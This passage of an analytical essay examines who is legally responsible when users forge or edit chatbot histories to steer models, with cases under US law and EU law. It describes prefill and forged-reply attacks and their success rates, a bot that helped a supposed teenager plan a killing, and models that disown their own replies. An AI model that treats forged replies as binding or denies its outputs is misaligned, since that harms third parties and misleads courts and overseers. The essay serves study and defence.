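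The two sides' supporters describe the ruling on free speech differently. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, says in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* that the judge concluded chatbot outputs lack the human intent needed for speech. In the heading Goldman quotes from the decision, the court is more cautious, saying it was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage".

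Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 adds another uncertainty. It generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. OpenAI relies on it in Raine, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The Texas complaint argues that Section 230 does not protect Character.AI because the company itself creates what its bots write.

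Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. If a user completely rewrote a reply, the company can reasonably argue that the user provided it. That argument is much weaker for the model's next reply, because the company's model generated those words, even if a forged message influenced them. With a prefill, the user and the model may each write part of the same sentence. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to generated text, so neither side should rely on it.

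When a user harms someone else, the company can also deny that it had any duty to prevent the harm. In a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A forged history could help such a defense because it makes the user's intent to deceive the system clearer, but it could also hurt the defense because it may be a warning sign that the company could have noticed.

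### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess and manage the risks of such misuse. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so the duties wouldn't cover every chatbot that lets users edit the conversation history.

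A separate part of the Act covers the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must do adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and must reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't mention forged replies, but researchers have documented them so well that a testing programme that left them out would be hard to defend.

The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive gives them that right for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to put it into national law, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

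Several features of the new directive bear on edited histories:

- Software counts as a product, so there is no need for the American debate about whether an app resembles a physical object.
- A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble says this can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and gives the foreseeable behaviour of children as an example.
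- A company can't use its terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.
- If the injured person was partly at fault, a court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.
- If a third party contributed to the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.

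Under the rules on fault, compensation depends partly on who was hurt. A user who forged a reply and followed the dangerous advice it produced might recover little. If the user injured a neighbour by following that advice, the neighbour could claim the full amount from the manufacturer, provided the product was defective. To prove a defect, the neighbour would have to show that people were entitled to expect a model to resist forged histories, and nobody yet knows how much resistance courts will expect.

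### Three views of responsibility

One view is that the user is responsible for the output. Someone who forges a reply falsely attributes words to the chatbot to get something it was trained to refuse. The user chose the goal and usually knows that the provider forbids it. If a burglar lies to get into a locksmith's class, most people would blame the burglar. Holding companies responsible could also make them remove editing features that novelists and developers use for good reasons.

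The defence that "the user did it" is most persuasive when the user wrote the harmful text. It is less persuasive when the model added something the user didn't have. Someone who forges "Yes, I can help" hasn't written a recipe for a nerve agent. Similarly, when the Times supplied an opening, it was the model that supplied the article. The defence tends to blur the difference between steering a model towards a text and supplying that text.

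The opposing view is that the company should answer for predictable uses of the system it designed. It decided whether to include an edit button, whether to accept unsigned histories and whether to add filters. It knows far more than any user about how its model reacts to a forged reply. It can also spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, while an injured family can't. The Texas complaint makes a version of this last argument.

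That complaint also argues that users have no real control over Character.AI's bots. The lawyers created a character called Clean Talker, whose instructions said it would never swear, but it listed swear words as soon as they asked. Another character agreed to tell a story even though its instructions said it never would. These tests show that a written description doesn't reliably control a bot, but they don't show that users have little influence. An edited reply may be more powerful than a description because the model treats it as something it has already said. The complaint also says that the opening greeting is the only bot text a user can write, but users can also rewrite a bot's replies with the edit button.

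A standard way to decide how much care is reasonable comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if its cost B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a check on edited histories costs $1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is $2.5 million a year, so the company should add the check. If the check reduced the chance only to 0.9%, the expected saving would be $500,000 a year, which is less than the check costs. This reasoning supports holding a company responsible for cheap, effective precautions without making it pay for everything its users do. However, nobody can estimate the probability of rare disasters well.

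Under the view that responsibility follows control, each party is responsible for what it could have changed. The user controls whether to forge the history and how to use the answer. The deployer controls the edit button and whether its server checks histories. The provider controls the model's training, the filters and the API rules. More than one of them can be at fault for the same harm.

This is the most convincing of the three, but control can't be the only consideration. A hacker who carefully defeats every safeguard has less technical control than the provider but is much more to blame. Intent, knowledge and age matter too. Sharing responsibility can leave a victim worse off if each company blames the others. The EU directive therefore lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company and leaves the companies to divide the cost.

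### An adult who forges a reply

In the first test case, an adult uses an API to forge a message in which the model agrees to help, gets instructions for a dangerous attack and carries it out. The user bears most of the moral responsibility, and a prosecutor could easily show intent. The victims may still have a claim against the provider.

Part of that claim concerns causation, and testing could help to answer it. Let q₀ be the chance of a harmful answer without the forgery and q₁ the chance with it. If the forgery only ever makes harm more likely, the share of harmful answers that it accounts for is:

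(q₁ − q₀) / q₁

Struppek and colleagues' prefill tests give some idea of how much the effect of tampering can vary between models. With up to 115 attempts per request, Qwen3-Next Instruct answered 7% of harmful requests without prefills and 97% with them, so the prefills account for about 93% of the requests it answered with them. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 83% and 99%, so the share is about 16%. A provider can't put much blame on the tampering if its model would probably have answered anyway.

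Even when q₀ is low, the provider could still be at fault for an answer that the forgery made possible if it left out reliable, inexpensive filters. Anthropic estimated that its filters for weapons questions add roughly 1% to computing, which makes expense a weaker excuse for leaving them out. A provider that trained against known forgeries, filtered the answers and monitored accounts has a much better defence, even if one determined person got through.

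### A distressed minor who edits a companion's messages

In the second case, a 14-year-old rewrites a companion bot's reply to make it more loving, more sexual or more despairing. It would be a mistake to treat this like the adult's forgery, even though the child wrote the edited words. The child isn't trying to get something dangerous from a system that would otherwise refuse, and may be editing because of the same distress that puts them at risk.

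Companies can foresee that minors will use an edit button. Character.AI advertised its app to teenagers, and according to the Texas complaint, Apple's store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up until July 2024. Removing the button for minors was feasible, since Character.AI later did it. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but a court may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies this.

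The company still shouldn't be blamed for text the user wrote. If every sexual message in a log was the user's own edit, and the bot's next replies tried to change the subject, the claim that the bot groomed the child would be false. If the bot took up each edit and went further, the edits would explain how the conversation started without excusing the bot's later replies. A deployer also sees each edit as it happens, so it could respond to repeated edits towards self-harm by offering help or restricting the feature. A forged history sent through an API might give no such clue.

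The deployer should bear most of the responsibility here. It chose to offer the button to children and was best placed to notice how they used it. The model provider's share depends on how much it knew about the product. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had helped to build Character.AI's model into the app, and the judge let them argue that Google was a "component part manufacturer", like a company that supplies brakes to a carmaker. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that licenses a model strictly liable for what others build with it, which might lead companies to stop licensing their models. Limiting such claims to providers that took a substantial part in the integration would reduce this risk.

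### A developer who passes on unverified histories

In the third case, a small travel company's website stores each chat in the visitor's browser and sends whatever chat history the browser returns to a model provider. A visitor forges a reply in which the assistant promises a full refund, then asks the model to confirm the promise, and it does.

The company shouldn't owe the visitor a refund, because the visitor invented the promise. But the company can't easily prove this, because it didn't check the history. If it had stored the chats on its own server or signed them, it could have rejected the forgery or identified it afterwards.

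The outcome changes if someone else is harmed, for example if the visitor uses the same weakness to make the assistant reveal another customer's booking. That customer did nothing wrong, and the developer controlled both the storage and the assistant's access to bookings. The developer's position would be worse if it had ignored a warning in the provider's documentation or the published research on unprotected website plugins.

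The provider has a smaller share of the responsibility. It can state clearly that it doesn't check who wrote the assistant messages, offer a way to check, and make the safer option the default, but it needn't reject every message it can't verify. If it advertises the model as resistant to manipulation without mentioning forged histories, a developer could reasonably claim to have relied on the advertisement.

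### Publishers of open weights

Someone who publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all control over how people use them, so if responsibility follows control, the publisher is responsible mainly for the decision to release. Relevant factors include what the model can do, what testing had shown and whether the publisher disclosed the weaknesses. In FAR.AI's tests, prefills got several leading open models to give harmful answers to nearly all requests, so a publisher today can't plausibly treat refusal training as a strong barrier against the person running the model.

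A publisher can reply that the attacker might have obtained the same information elsewhere, and that open weights help researchers, small companies and people who need privacy. These are good arguments about most models, but they become weaker as the possible harm grows, because a publisher who turns out to be wrong can't withdraw the copies.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption can cover a hobbyist who shares a model, but not a company that uses a free model to sell other services. A business that builds a free model into a commercial product can be liable for the product's defects. So can someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. This could include a person who removes a model's refusals and puts the altered version on the market.

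### Good-faith testers

A tester may send the same forged history as an attacker. The two cases differ in purpose, in what happens to the output and in whether anyone is harmed. Terms that prohibit all attempts to bypass safeguards don't make these distinctions.

This also matters outside security research. An obvious way for a newspaper to check whether a model has memorised its articles is to give the model the start of one, as the Times did. A company that could dismiss every such result as a breach of its terms would have a great deal of control over the evidence against it. But a tester can also mislead by presenting the best of 10,000 attempts as typical.

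The Texas lawyers' tests have a similar limitation. In one, a tester posing as a high-school student told a "Serial Killer" bot about wanting to kill a rival, and over the course of an hour the bot helped plan the killing. This is strong evidence that the app lacked an adequate safeguard in November 2024, but it doesn't show how often real teenagers had such conversations.

Testers can make their results more useful and their good faith easier to show if they keep the complete history, mark any text they wrote in the model's place, and report how many attempts they made. They should also keep dangerous answers private and tell the provider before publishing. In return, the provider could promise not to ban or sue testers who follow these rules.

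### The transcript as proof

All three disputes depend partly on chat records, and a user can edit a record to accuse a company as well as to steer its model. A user could rewrite a harmless reply, take a screenshot and present it as something the chatbot said. American courts admit such records fairly easily. The side offering the record needs enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that side claims, and the other side can then dispute its authenticity before the jury.

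The available types of evidence answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What was on a screen | Edits, missing turns and discarded answers |
| Copy saved by the user or developer | The text in more detail | Whether somebody changed it |
| Provider's or deployer's log | What the model received and returned | Whether the company kept complete records |
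| Signed history | Which replies the provider really sent, and in what order | Discarded branches |
| Rerunning the conversation | How often a model answers this way | What it answered the first time |

An "edited" label helps only if a screenshot includes it. API logs also need careful reading, because a request contains the entire history the developer sent, including any forged replies. An investigator has to compare each assistant message in the request with the replies the provider sent earlier. If a message matches none of them, somebody changed it or wrote it from scratch, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as summarising old turns.

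The company usually holds the best records, which puts the other side at a disadvantage. The Texas families had screenshots of a fraction of one boy's chats and said that the company alone had the rest. Providers also keep many records for only a limited time, so anyone who expects a dispute has good reason to ask the company to preserve the logs straight away. Keeping everyone's chats for longer would make more evidence available, but it would also expose many people's private conversations in disputes unrelated to them.

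Asking the model whether it wrote a reply is a poor substitute for these records, since models sometimes disown their own work.

Even an authenticated reply may mislead if it was the only harmful one among 500 regenerations. The court also needs the discarded answers, and the weight it gives them should depend on the claim. One long verbatim answer may be enough for a newspaper to show that a model memorised an article, but a state trying to show that a chatbot routinely endangers children needs to know how often harmful answers appear when nobody is trying to produce them.
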